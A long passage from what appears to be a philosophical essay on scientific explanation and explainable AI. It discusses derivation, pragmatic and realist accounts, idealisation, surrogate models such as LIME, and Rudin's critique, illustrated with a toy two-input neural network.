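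If the network classifies an image as dense, Erasmus and colleagues would explain this by listing the numbers that encode the image, the connections between the units, all the weights, and the rule that the system picks the most probable category. The classification follows from these premises. They also list the output value as a premise, but it is better left out, since a derivation that assumes its own conclusion explains nothing.

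Erasmus and colleagues argue, against a common view, that complexity makes a network harder to understand but not harder to explain. If a conclusion follows from a law L, it also follows from any set of more detailed laws that jointly entail L. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals, or by giving detailed laws of force, friction and motion. The longer derivation is harder to understand but is still a derivation. They reach the same conclusion for statistical explanations and two kinds of mechanistic explanation.

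This argument is only as good as the accounts of explanation it relies on. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant premises, such as the hexing of the salt, can make a derivation much worse without stopping it from being an explanation. They add that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way, but some of it is, at least for a given output. When the two-input network receives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, three of its nine numbers (the two weights on *b* and the weight of −2 on *h2*) are multiplied by zero. We could change all three to any other numbers and *y* would still be 1. A derivation that cites their actual values is valid even though those values make no difference to the output.

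It is also unclear which premise is the law. Even if all the apples in Salmon's refrigerator are yellow, this doesn't explain why any one of them is, and a red apple would not turn yellow if he put it there. A network's equations are more like laws, because we can use them to work out what the network would output if the input were different. But they describe one particular object, which Hempel and Oppenheim did not allow a fundamental law to do. They did allow *derived* laws to mention particular things, as Kepler's laws mention our solar system, if those laws follow from fundamental ones.

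An engineer could try to derive the network's equations from the physics of the chip and its wiring. The laws in the explanation would then be physical laws that engineers usually leave out because they take them for granted. But if what needs explaining is just the value of a mathematical function, the derivation is a proof that uses arithmetic and no laws of nature.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat a *trace*, the full record of how a network *f* computes the output *y* from the input *x*, as a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Every output of every network has a trace. They call it the "straightforward explanation", but they think it is typically a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. In the two-input network, the trace is almost the same as the engineer's explanation. A trace of the mammogram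 network would contain millions of multiplications and would not mention anything that a radiologist looks for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations in terms of *features*, the concepts that a network learned in training.

They reach a different conclusion from Erasmus and colleagues, but both call the full derivation an explanation and both want something easier to understand. Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions don't help us find that easier explanation, because a trace already satisfies the demand for a valid derivation as well as any argument could. A defender of the conditions might treat the trace as the ideal and say that shorter explanations are good when they convey part of it. Peter Railton proposed something similar for explanation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a text full of irrelevant detail should count as an ideal. For example, adding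 which customers paid by cheque doesn't improve an economist's explanation of the price of oranges.

### Deriving the input from the output

Suppose an engineer can see that *y* is 1 and *b* is 0 but can't see *a*. With *b* at 0, the network's equations reduce to *y* = ReLU(*a*) − 2·ReLU(*a* − 1). If *a* were 0, *y* would be 0, so *a* must be 1. This derivation is valid, its premises are true, and it uses the same equations as the trace. But *a* is 1 because somebody entered a 1, not because *y* is 1. If the engineer overwrites *y* with 0, *a* will still be 1.

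A realist concludes that deriving a fact isn't enough to explain it, because an explanation also has to start from what the fact depends on. The engineer has learned that *a* is 1 but not why, and the surveyor is in the same position with the flagpole's height.

A defender of derivation might reply that the output comes after the input, so it can't be an antecedent condition. That is correct, but the same problem arises within a single layer. If both inputs are 1, then *h2* is 1, from which it follows that *a* + *b* = 2 and therefore that *h1* = 2. The two hidden units can compute their values at the same time, yet neither value explains the other. Both depend on the inputs, and setting *h2* to 0 would not change *h1*.

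Unification doesn't help here either. In this network, *a* and *b* determine *y*, but *y* and *b* also determine *a*, so the backward pattern covers all four cases, just as the forward pattern does. Most classifiers, by contrast, give many images the same label, so nobody can recover the image from the label alone. A unificationist could prefer the forward pattern for those networks because it yields more conclusions. But that preference would depend on the network discarding information, and an output doesn't explain its input even when no information is lost.

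Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, discusses a related proposal that explanations run from input to output because a change in the input fixes the output, while a change in the output could come from many different inputs. He rejects it, partly because programs can calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. Once we specify "smallest" precisely enough, the output can fix the input too. In the two-input network, with *b* held at 0, *a* would have been 0 if *y* had been 0.

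Buijsman's own solution relies on how programs run. He regards machine learning systems as abstract mathematical objects, so strictly speaking they contain no causes. But any machine that runs one has to compute some values before others, and it uses the earlier values to determine the later ones. A defender of derivation could therefore require that each step of an explanation derive a value from the values the program uses to compute it. This excludes the argument from *y* to *a*, and also the one from *h2* to *h1*, because the program never uses *h2* to compute *h1*. It would not be enough to require that each value be derived from values computed earlier, since a program could compute *h2* before *h1*.

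This repair works, but it concedes most of the realist's position. There is an objective fact about which values a program uses to compute others, and this relation runs in one direction. The defender can still say that the relation holds between steps in a specification rather than between events. Buijsman, however, is willing to rely on the direction of causation in the machines that carry out the steps.

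Derivation is more plausible as a form of explanation when there are no steps to follow. Buijsman's example is a 2016 theorem about fairness by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of another have a disease, and a test flags 90% of the people who have it and 10% of those who don't. The error rates are the same for both groups, but the test flags 50% of the first group (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) and 26% of the second (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). In general, if a test flags a share *t* of the people who have the disease and a share *f* of those who don't, the shares flagged in two groups with disease rates *p* and *q* differ by (*p* − *q*)(*t* − *f*). The difference disappears only if the groups have the same disease rate or the test flags healthy people as often as sick ones.

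This explains why retraining can't produce a useful test that has equal error rates and also flags both groups equally often. Buijsman notes that such a constraint doesn't involve one part of a procedure running before another, so the order of execution can't give the explanation its direction. Hempel and Oppenheim's account doesn't quite fit the case either, because the general premise in the derivation is algebra, not an empirical law.

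## Explanation as an answer to someone's question

Hempel treated the flagpole as a practical problem about which derivations people can use. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, made people's purposes part of explanation itself. He argued that explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context in which somebody wants to know something, and that earlier philosophers had left out the context. On his account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different why-questions in different contexts.

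In the notation of *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), a why-question is Q = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩:

- The *topic*, *P*, is the fact that the person asks about.
- The *contrast class*, *X*, contains the topic and the alternatives that the person has in mind.
- The *relevance relation*, *R*, is the relation that an answer must bear to the topic and the contrast class.

Van Fraassen's example is "Why is this conductor warped?" Someone who asks this may want to know why this conductor is warped when the one next to it is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. These questions have the same topic but different contrast classes. *R* can vary too. One person may want to know what bent the metal, while another, who assumes the shape is deliberate, may want to know what purpose the shape serves.

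An answer *A* has the form "*P* in contrast to the rest of *X* because *A*". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *P* and *A* must be true, the other members of *X* must be false, and *A* must bear *R* to the topic and the contrast class. A good answer *favours* the topic over its alternatives, which is less demanding than Hempel's requirement that a statistical explanation make its explanandum probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an answer can favour the topic without even raising its probability. Suppose a football team has a 60% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing, and heavy rain changes these to 20%, 25% and 55%. The rain makes a draw less likely, but it favours a draw over a win, so it can help to explain why the team drew rather than won. An answer is a poor one if another answer *screens it off*, making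 it irrelevant to the topic's probability. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm, but not once we know that the air pressure has dropped.

Van Fraassen has a further reason for tying explanation to people's purposes. He defends *constructive empiricism*, the view that science aims at theories that are correct about what we can observe, and that we can accept a theory without believing what it claims about unobservable things. If explaining is just something people do with theories, then the fact that a theory explains a lot doesn't require anyone to believe in the unobservable things it describes.

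### Different questions about one output

Suppose again that the two-input network receives 1 and 0 and outputs 1. If someone asks "Why 1 rather than 0?", the contrast class consists of the two outputs. The network can output 0 if both hidden units are 0, or if *h1* is 2 and *h2* is 1. A full answer has to exclude both cases, and the answer that *h1* is 1 and *h2* is 0 does so.

"Why 1 on this input rather than on 1 and 1?" gets a different answer. With inputs of 1 and 1, *h1* is higher, which by itself would raise the output. The output is lower only because *h2* is now 1, so the network subtracts 2. If we compare the original input with 0 and 0, *h2* is 0 both times, and the answer is that *h1* is 1 instead of 0. The choice of comparison therefore determines which hidden unit we should mention. "Why 1 on this input rather than on 0 and 1?" has no answer, and we can reject it, because the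 network outputs 1 on both inputs and so a member of the question's contrast class that should be false is true.

A question can compare the network's output with one it did not give, as in "Why wasn't the output 0?", or compare what the network does on two inputs. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) defines a notion of contrastive explanation for each kind of question, using equations that state which values depend on which, and demonstrates both on classification and planning.

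We can also keep the contrast and change *R*. Someone who learns that the network comes from a textbook may want to know what an output of 1 is for. We can tell them that it marks inputs that differ, and we don't need to mention the hidden units.

Räz doubts that every explanation needs a contrast. If a predictor is simple enough, such as a linear formula with a few variables, describing the whole formula fully answers an open question about one of its outputs. The description also answers every narrower question about what the predictor would have done with other inputs.

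### The tower and its shadow

In *The Tower and the Shadow*, a story from the same 1980 book, a guest complains about the long shadow of a tower. His host explains the shadow's length in the usual way, by the tower's height. But on another explanation, the tower is that high because its builder wanted a shadow of a certain length. The moral seems to be that whether the height explains the shadow or the shadow explains the height depends on the context. If so, the direction of an explanation comes from what people want to know, and there need not be any such direction in nature.

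Kitcher and Salmon replied in 1987 that the builder's desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. A small change to the story supports them. If a neighbour's new house had blocked the sun just as the tower was finished, the tower would never have cast its shadow on the terrace, but it would have been just as high, and for the same reason. Similarly, a tester who wants an output of 1 from the two-input network may leave *b* at 0 and enter 1 for *a*. The tester's wish for that output explains the input, and would still explain it if the machine broke down before producing it.

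The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a different example on van Fraassen's behalf. Bad weather normally explains plane crashes and not the reverse, but a crash might explain bad weather if the plane was carrying explosives through an unstable atmosphere. In that case, though, the crash would cause the weather. The explanation reverses because the circumstances are different, as a realist would expect, and it would do so whatever anyone was interested in.

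### Whether anything can explain anything

Kitcher and Salmon object more generally that van Fraassen doesn't restrict *R*. For any two true statements, we can define a relation that holds between them, and one will then answer a question about the other. They imagine a relation of "astral influence" between the time of a person's death and the positions of the stars and planets at that time. If someone with this relation in mind asks why a person died when they did, a list of planetary positions will count as an explanation. In the two-input network, we could define "order influence" as a relation between an output and the order of the inputs. The claim that the output is 1 because the 1 came first would then be an explanation too.

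Pragmatists can reply that context includes scientific knowledge. Since current science doesn't recognise astral influence, nobody who asks for a scientific explanation is asking about it. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani 2016) similarly argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context. But Kitcher and Salmon think that any restriction strong enough to exclude astral influence would commit van Fraassen to the view, which he rejects, that theories have an objective virtue beyond being right about what we observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that appealing to current science doesn't help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

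A pragmatist may answer that no theory of explanation does any better. This reply has some force when the rival is the deductive-nomological model, which allows us to explain why salt dissolved by deriving it from the fact that the salt was hexed. It has less force when the rival is a causal theory, which can rule out astral influence without relying on anyone's beliefs about what is relevant.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) takes this causal route. It treats explanations as acts of communication that cite causal information, and defines causes by what would happen under interventions. The order of the inputs is then irrelevant, because swapping them leaves the output at 1. The paper also notes that followers of van Fraassen could define relevance this way. That would answer the objection, but it would also concede the realist's point that *R* has to be a relation in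 the world, at least in causal explanations.

Naik and Turán's *Explanation from Specification* (2020), which applies van Fraassen's theory to AI, is more permissive. It includes the relevance relation *R* in a specification of the kind of explanation the user wants. This deals with the complaint that *R* is vague, but the paper doesn't require *R* to be causal or logical, and its account of *R* involves no notion of truth, so a user could still specify something like astral influence.

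### Correct answers and good answers

Peter Achinstein's 1983 theory starts with the act of explaining. To explain something, in his view, a speaker must intend to make it understandable by giving the audience knowledge of a correct answer to a question. The question doesn't have to be a why-question. Achinstein calls an explanation correct if the answer is true, and good if it also suits the audience. For example, Maxwell's equations are correct, but they don't help someone who wants to get the lights back on after they have gone out.

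Achinstein thinks that the quality of scientific explanations depends on interests too. To explain how atoms scatter alpha particles, Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1911 that an atom's positive charge is concentrated in a small nucleus. Achinstein considers this a good explanation because physicists wanted one at the subatomic level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the nucleus may have been relevant because of facts about scattering rather than facts about physicists. A theory that makes quality depend on the audience is also hard to turn into a measurement. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021), which applies Achinstein's ideas to software that explains AI, observes that he seems to reject any numerical measure of how pertinent an answer is.

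Räz identifies two threats to the objectivity of explanations. One is *radical subject-dependence*, in which the person asking decides what counts as an explanation, so even their mood could affect it. The other is a lack of *factivity*, meaning that the explanation is not entirely true. A theory can face either threat without the other. For example, an explanation by astral influence may contain only true statements about planets, but it counts as relevant only because somebody chose an odd relation of relevance. A simplified model that every expert uses may be false without depending on any one person.

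Räz thinks we can't fully avoid either threat. People have to be able to grasp an explanation, but the full history of a model's output is too long to grasp, so we have to leave things out or distort them. He makes explanation depend less on individuals by asking what a trained scientific community can grasp. The threats are more serious for someone who judges explanations only by their use to an audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) recommends pragmatic theories for AI but concedes that a wildly inaccurate or deceptive explanation might be useful to someone with the right goals.

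Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the audience a more limited role. He defines a model as explainable to a stakeholder, such as a developer or a loan applicant, if it comes with a method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the model made its decision. So a model can be explainable to its developer but not to an applicant. But for Fleisher, an explanation consists of information about causal patterns, which are regularities in what happens when someone intervenes, whoever receives it. If a bank explains a rejection by telling an applicant that their income was too low, income must really have driven the decision. He relaxes factivity to some extent by allowing idealised explanations.

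In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez abandons factivity more openly. Disagreeing with Erasmus and colleagues, he argues that nobody can state a true derivation of a deep network's output, because we have no direct access to its hidden layers and many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. This argument is weak when someone has a copy of the model, since they can read its weights instead of inferring them from the data.

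Páez's positive proposal doesn't depend on that argument. He thinks that people who ask for explanations of AI mostly need understanding, which he measures by success in using a system. Someone who understands a model can work out what it would have done with a different input, repair it, profit from it or game it. A *surrogate model*, a simpler model that approximates the original, can help with this if it is "true enough". What counts as understanding also changes over time. Páez cites an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which seventeenth-century physicists found forces intelligible only between bodies in contact, but accepted action at a distance after Newton's success.

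Even so, once we have chosen a task, success at it is objective. The rule about differing inputs won't help anyone predict the effect of changing *h2* in the two-input network, however satisfying they find the rule. Páez's account is therefore not radically subject-dependent, even though it isn't factive.

### A theory of a classifier made of boxes

Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, borrow van Fraassen's view of science as well as his view of explanation. They treat a trained classifier as a phenomenon to study, build a theory of its behaviour and then use the theory to answer questions. Their algorithm is called CoBoT, short for Constructive Box Theorizer. It takes in:

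- the classifier and a new input;
- a record of earlier observations and the theory built from them;
- a *local explainer*, a separate method that scores how much each feature of an input contributed to its label;
- a rule for selecting the most important features from these scores, which can include a maximum number.

It returns an updated theory made up of boxes, each with a label and a range of values for each of a few features. In a data set about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a box might cover shells within a certain range of lengths and weights.

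For each new input, CoBoT obtains the classifier's label and the set of important features. It then looks for a box that uses the same features and contains the input. If there is none, it creates one for the input. If there is one with the right label, nothing changes. If the box has the wrong label, CoBoT splits it into one box for each observation inside it. Whenever CoBoT adds boxes to an existing group, it tries to merge those that are close together and have the same label, but undoes any merger that would overlap another box with the same features.

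Müller and colleagues consider a theory adequate if it agrees with every observation so far, predicts the classifier's labels well enough on new inputs, and can accommodate new observations through an algorithm. A user who asks why an input got its label receives the box around that input. If the user asks which other class the input came closest to, the answer also includes the nearest box with a different label.

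Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on three small networks. The abalone network was right about only 64% of shells, but a theory of it has to match its labels, including the mistaken ones. One version of CoBoT produced a theory with 72 boxes that matched 87% of the network's labels on new inputs. Another version, with a different local explainer and up to four features per box, used only 13 boxes and matched 98%. With the best settings, the theories matched at least 97% of the labels for all three networks. But on a breast cancer data set, a local explainer called LIME gave no usable scores for 56% of the inputs, and no version that used it matched half of the network's labels. Müller and colleagues recommend switching to another explainer in such cases, since they regard the most practical one as the best.

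An adequate theory of the two-input network can leave out *h1* and *h2*. Suppose the local explainer marks both inputs as important every time. CoBoT makes one box for each of the four possible inputs. It can't merge the two boxes labelled 1, because a box that contained both would also contain the inputs 0 and 0 and the inputs 1 and 1. It can't merge the two boxes labelled 0 either, because that box would also contain the inputs labelled 1. The finished theory just lists the four inputs with their outputs, and it meets all three criteria.

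Müller and colleagues do want more than this. They restrict the boxes to features that the local explainer marks as important so that the theory will reflect how the classifier reaches its labels, a property they call *internal fidelity*. But they treat this property as a pragmatic virtue, like keeping the rules short, not as part of adequacy. On a dried-bean data set, two versions with up to two features per box matched 94% and 97% of the labels. One used 74 different sets of features and the other 52, so they must have cited different features for some inputs. The difference in accuracy doesn't show which features the network relied on.

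Müller and colleagues do not count fidelity to a model's internals as part of adequacy, because they take a black box's reasoning to be unobservable by definition. That is fair for someone who can only submit inputs and read the labels, but a researcher with the weights can record every hidden value. They also describe observations as things we make through measurements, and by that standard the hidden values are observable too. A constructive empiricist with access to the network should therefore require a theory to be right about those values.

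### Explanations that do not lie in the model

People who design methods for explaining AI disagree about whether there is an explanation to find. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, compare four methods that trace a network's output back to its input. They conclude that the designers of the original method assumed that explanations exist and can be calculated. The designers of a later one, layer-wise relevance propagation, stipulated what an explanation is and supported their method mainly with the visual quality of its results. These assumptions affect what users may conclude from a method, but they don't change what the network does. For example, a *gradient*, which measures how sensitive an output is to a small change in an input, has the same value whatever its user believes about explanation.

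Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) argue in *Emergent, not Immanent* that an explanation emerges from the model, the people, the data, the tools and the setting together, rather than lying in the model waiting to be discovered. They base this on Karen Barad's *agential realism*, which, despite its name, is not realism in Kim's sense. Barad holds that there is no boundary between an observer and what they observe until a particular practice of observing draws one. Barad calls drawing this boundary an "agential cut". A contrastive question ("why this rather than that?") makes such a cut because the person who asks it helps to determine what the explanation will be. Morreale and colleagues therefore think that a good interface should present several explanations rather than settle on one.

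Morreale and colleagues support this with a case in which researchers had grouped several of a model's *features*, or patterns of activation, under the name "Michael Jordan". Some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to Jordan. Morreale and colleagues see this as researchers imposing human categories on a model. The label does seem poor, but we can know that only because the features respond to some things more than others, whatever anyone calls them.

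They also imagine a developer who investigates what a music generator has learned about the word "sacred". The developer varies the prompts and the training data, and other people annotate the resulting songs. The developer might find that organs and choirs appear only when the training data include songs from a particular region. People with different interests might never have looked for this, but the finding is a claim about what the songs depend on, and it could be false.

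A defender of agential realism could say that researchers produce such facts by measuring them. This is partly right, since if a researcher sets *h2* to 1 while the inputs are 1 and 0, the network outputs −1 only because of that intervention. But the researcher did not choose what output the intervention would produce.

### What a realist can accept

A realist can accept that people's interests determine which question an explanation should answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hempel's theory is not threatened if one person wants to know about the photoelectric effect and another about starlight. Contrast classes only make it clearer what someone wants to know. Interests would threaten the theory if they still determined whether something explained the explanandum after people had fully specified it.

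By this test, much of van Fraassen's theory is compatible with realism. Once a person has fixed the topic, the contrast class and *R*, it isn't up to them whether an answer bears *R* to the topic and contrast class. If *R* is causation, the order of the two inputs doesn't explain the output, even to someone interested in the order. A realist can therefore accept any *R* that is a real dependence, and can treat the choice between causes and underlying structure as part of choosing the question. Salmon suggested a similar combination, in which Railton's ideal text would contain the objectively relevant facts and people would select from them according to their interests.

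The realist has to reject the idea that any other relation would do as well. Van Fraassen's ranking of answers is also a problem, because it uses probabilities that depend on background beliefs. Two people with different beliefs could rank the same answers to the same question differently without either being mistaken.

Fleisher's definition largely passes the test, as does *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. The audience affects what we should say in both accounts, but causation determines whether it is correct. Achinstein's theory passes as an account of the act of explaining. Under it, an explanation is correct only if the answer is true, though a realist will still want to know what makes a "because" statement true. A realist can also accept Páez's account of understanding, but can't infer that a surrogate is right about a model's workings from the fact that people use it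 successfully. Morreale and colleagues are right that people choose which comparisons to make, but a realist can't accept that the result of a comparison has no existence apart from the people who make it.

Even on a realist view, letting people's interests determine the question can do harm. Räz considers a person who receives an unfavourable decision and asks which small changes to their data would have reversed it. Asking this takes the model for granted. A true answer may tell the person how much more they need to earn, when the better question was why anyone used that model to decide.

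## Whether a simplified or partly false explanation can be correct

The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P* and volume *V* of a gas to its temperature *T* and the amount of gas *n*, with *R* a constant. It helps explain why a sealed balloon swells as it rises into thinner air. But physicists derive the law by assuming that molecules take up no space and never attract or repel one another, which is not true of any real gas.

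Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion of this kind an *idealisation*. If a correct explanation has to match the world in every respect, the gas law explains nothing, and few usable explanations are correct. Omissions are less of a problem for realists than false claims, such as the one in the derivation of the gas law. The engineer's explanation of the two-input network leaves out the voltages in the chip, but everything in it is true, and (ER) requires only that an explanation carry some information about what determines the explanandum.

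### Explanations as things and as descriptions

Salmon's ontic view seems to avoid the problem. In *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, Oleksowicz (2023) traces this view to Coffa, who thought that whatever produced an event explains it and that sentences only report the explanation. Craver has revived the view for *mechanisms*, which are organised sets of parts and activities that together produce a phenomenon. He counts the flow of ions itself as the explanation of the action potential, and only a description of that flow can be idealised.

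Craver treats idealisation as a problem about how models refer to the world, not about explanation. He adds that an idealised model presupposes a real explanation that we can judge it against. Oleksowicz objects that this only moves the problem, because we still need to know how we can learn from a partly false model why something happened. The objection seems right, since people can only give each other descriptions.

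Craver gives some guidance on which descriptions are good. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes gastric ulcers, though doctors once thought emotional stress did. The bacterial theory describes how ulcers actually arise, while the stress theory describes how they could possibly arise. Craver lets theories of how things actually work include false assumptions, such as that a nerve fibre is a perfect cylinder, provided they stay "within the limits of idealization". The phrase doesn't specify where those limits are.

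The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen object to calling mechanisms explanations. They argue that a scientist who gets a mechanism wrong has still offered an explanation, even though the mechanism it appeals to doesn't operate in nature. Like Bokulich, they conclude that explanations contain representations, not the things represented.

Gim (2023), in *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited*, separates three questions that philosophers have argued about under the labels "ontic" and "epistemic":

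- *What makes the explanans explain the explanandum?* Hempel's answer was logical derivation, and Salmon's was causation.
- *What sort of thing is an explanation?* For Craver it is a part of the world, and for Bechtel it is a representation.
- *What makes an explanation good?* Craver stresses accuracy and completeness about causes, while others stress intelligibility and generality.

Someone can give an ontic answer to one of these questions and an epistemic answer to another. Bechtel thinks that explanations are representations but agrees with Craver that a good one has to represent a real mechanism. Illari (2013) proposes a compromise that she thinks both of them already accept. On her view, a good mechanistic explanation must describe the parts and activities that produce the phenomenon, and do so in a form that scientists can understand, use and communicate.

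Philosophers still disagree about which demand comes first. Benjamin Sheredos gives priority to generality, because it makes clear what range of cases an explanation covers. Gim favours the epistemic answer to all three questions. Craver has relaxed his demand for completeness. In 2020 he and David Kaplan required a model to include only the factors that make the difference between a phenomenon and a specified alternative. Oleksowicz regards this as a move away from the ontic conception, because whether a detail matters then depends on the question somebody has asked. But a realist can accept the change, because the alternative, like van Fraassen's contrast class, only specifies the question. The relaxed requirement covers which details a model may omit, and leaves open which errors it may contain.

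### Getting the dependence right

In *Explanation, Truth and Structural Realism*, the philosopher James Woodward, who defines causes by what happens under interventions, allows an explanation to be wrong about what exists. But it must be roughly right about what depends on what and about the values it starts from. These requirements need to hold only within a range of conditions that we can specify.

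Newton's law of gravitation is one of his examples. The force between two bodies is *F* = *Gm₁m₂*/*r*², so doubling the distance *r* cuts the force to a quarter. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime rather than as a force. But where gravity is weak, bodies move almost exactly as Newton's law implies, so the law can still explain why a moon stays in its orbit.

The gas law also passes Woodward's test at low pressures. If we heat a gas in a rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin, its pressure rises by about a tenth, as the law implies, even though the molecules do attract one another slightly. At high pressures the attractions matter, and physicists need a more complicated equation.

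The same standard applies to a network. An engineer might call *h2* in the two-input network a detector that switches on when both inputs are on. Strictly, *h2* is a number that the program computes from a sum, but the description is right about what *h2* depends on when each input is 0 or 1. The description fails outside that range. For inputs of 2 and 0, *h2* is 1 although only one input is on.

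Woodward does not accept every false explanation. If no mouse ate the cheese, saying that it is as if a mouse ate it does not explain why the cheese is gone. He also denies that we can believe an explanation because it would explain the facts well if it were true. A gene that caused both smoking and lung cancer would explain why the two go together. But people who smoke more and inhale more get more cancer, so the hypothesis would require a set of genes whose effects on smoking and on cancer matched at every level. Scientists rejected it because of evidence like this, not because it explained too little.

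### Whether the standard depends on us

Even if a correct explanation must track a dependence, we can ask why dependence is the right thing to track. Franklin-Hall's *The Meta-Explanatory Question* introduces the problem with a case from geology. Between 65 and 50 million years ago, India moved towards Eurasia at 14 centimetres a year, twice as fast as continents approach each other today. One hypothesis is that a column of rising lava pushed it.

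Suppose the lava did push India, but India would have moved just as fast without it. The lava then helps explain India's speed if an explanation may cite any causal influence, but not if it must cite something that made a difference to the speed. People can disagree about which standard is right while agreeing about everything that happened to India, so more geological evidence won't settle their disagreement.

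Franklin-Hall counts a person as a realist only if they accept some standard for explanations that is fully independent of us. Our concepts, abilities and interests must not affect what the standard requires explanations to cite or whether it is the right standard. Many philosophers who believe in objective causes are not realists in this sense. Peter Lipton suggested that causes explain their effects, and not the reverse, partly because people developed the practice of explaining in order to control events, and we control effects by changing their causes. On this view, the causal relation is objective, but it is explanatory because of our need for control. Franklin-Hall calls this view *functionalism* and also attributes it to Woodward.

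Franklin-Hall prefers a different argument against realism. Philosophers work out what explanations should cite by studying how scientists explain things, but evolution and culture shaped that practice. If people had been worse at gathering information, they might have been content to fit each event under a local regularity. If the right standard is independent of us, we would be very lucky if our practice matched it. A realist can reply that we learned the standard from experience, as we learn other facts. She doubts this, because explanations that follow rival standards can all be true and satisfy the people who hold those standards.

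This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the world settles what counts as an explanation, but less of a problem for someone who explains neural networks. If nobody wanted to repair or control a network, there might be no reason to prefer explanations that cite what its output depends on, but setting *h2* to 1 would still change the output. So even if our purposes make dependence the right standard, they don't determine whether a particular explanation meets it.

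### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after training. Many of these methods build a surrogate model, which approximates the original. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations "must be wrong". A completely faithful surrogate would equal the original and make it unnecessary, so a useful surrogate has to differ from the original somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust any of the surrogate's explanations.

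For Rudin, a more important problem is that a surrogate can match almost all of a model's predictions while using different features. American courts use a secret commercial model called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's predictions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may depend instead on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

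An explanation can match a model's outputs (*behavioural faithfulness*) without matching the intermediate steps that produce them (*faithfulness to the computation*). Rudin would rather call surrogates, simpler models that imitate another model's outputs, "summaries of predictions". For important decisions, she recommends models that people can read. For example, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

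In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a dilemma. If we know that a surrogate works in the same way as the original model, then the original was not a black box. If we don't, either the surrogate is unfaithful or we don't know whether it is faithful.

The COMPAS argument is sound, but the argument from complete faithfulness proves less than Rudin claims. The rule that the output is 1 when the inputs differ matches the two-input network on every input, yet it is not the same as the network and is easier to understand. An explanation of one output also doesn't have to replace the model. "The output was 1 because *h1* was 1 and *h2* was 0" is true, although nobody could run it as a program. The dilemma has a similar weakness, because someone may be able to confirm that a decision depended on income without understanding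 most of the model.

### Fleisher's defence of idealised surrogates

Fleisher accepts that a surrogate model computes something different from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs, but he argues that it can still provide significant understanding. Scientific models also differ from what they describe and make some false predictions, yet people still learn from them why things happen.

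His main example is LIME, which Müller and colleagues used as a local explainer in CoBoT. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, for instance with a different income or debt, and has the bank's model label each one. It then fits a linear model to the labels, giving the most weight to the copies most like the real application, and reports which features have the most influence in the linear model.

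Fleisher thinks that LIME's distortions have the same benefits as idealisations in science. They make the explanation simple enough to follow. They mark some features as unimportant by treating their influence as zero, much as the ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules. They also isolate one pattern among many. For example, biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours with a model that falsely assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but isolates the long-term advantage of returning favours. LIME similarly ignores large changes to an application and focuses on small ones, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make.

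Suppose the input to the two-input network is 1 and 0, and LIME considers only the two inputs that differ from it by one value. The linear model that fits all three inputs is *y* = *a* − *b*. It correctly predicts that changing *a* to 0, or *b* to 1, would make the output 0. But it incorrectly predicts −1 instead of 1 for the input 0 and 1, and it misdescribes the steps, because the network never subtracts *b* from *a*. The linear model therefore gives a correct answer to someone who asks which single change would have altered this output, but not to someone who asks how the network computed it.

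These explanations can also be useful in practice, as when LIME revealed that one classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. But simplicity and focus don't distinguish a good idealisation from a false explanation, since ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS was also simple and focused on one pattern. Marking features as unimportant helps only if they are unimportant. Fleisher calls these benefits defeasible evidence, and he concedes that LIME often disagrees with SHAP, another method that scores features. He claims only that there is no objection in principle to explaining black boxes this way.

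### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also thinks that falsehood is not a problem in itself, but she wants a way to tell which falsehoods are acceptable. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The institute later dropped the 5-kilometre limit because it put too much of the blame on farms. The gas law contains falsehoods too, but they don't distort the answers people use it to get.

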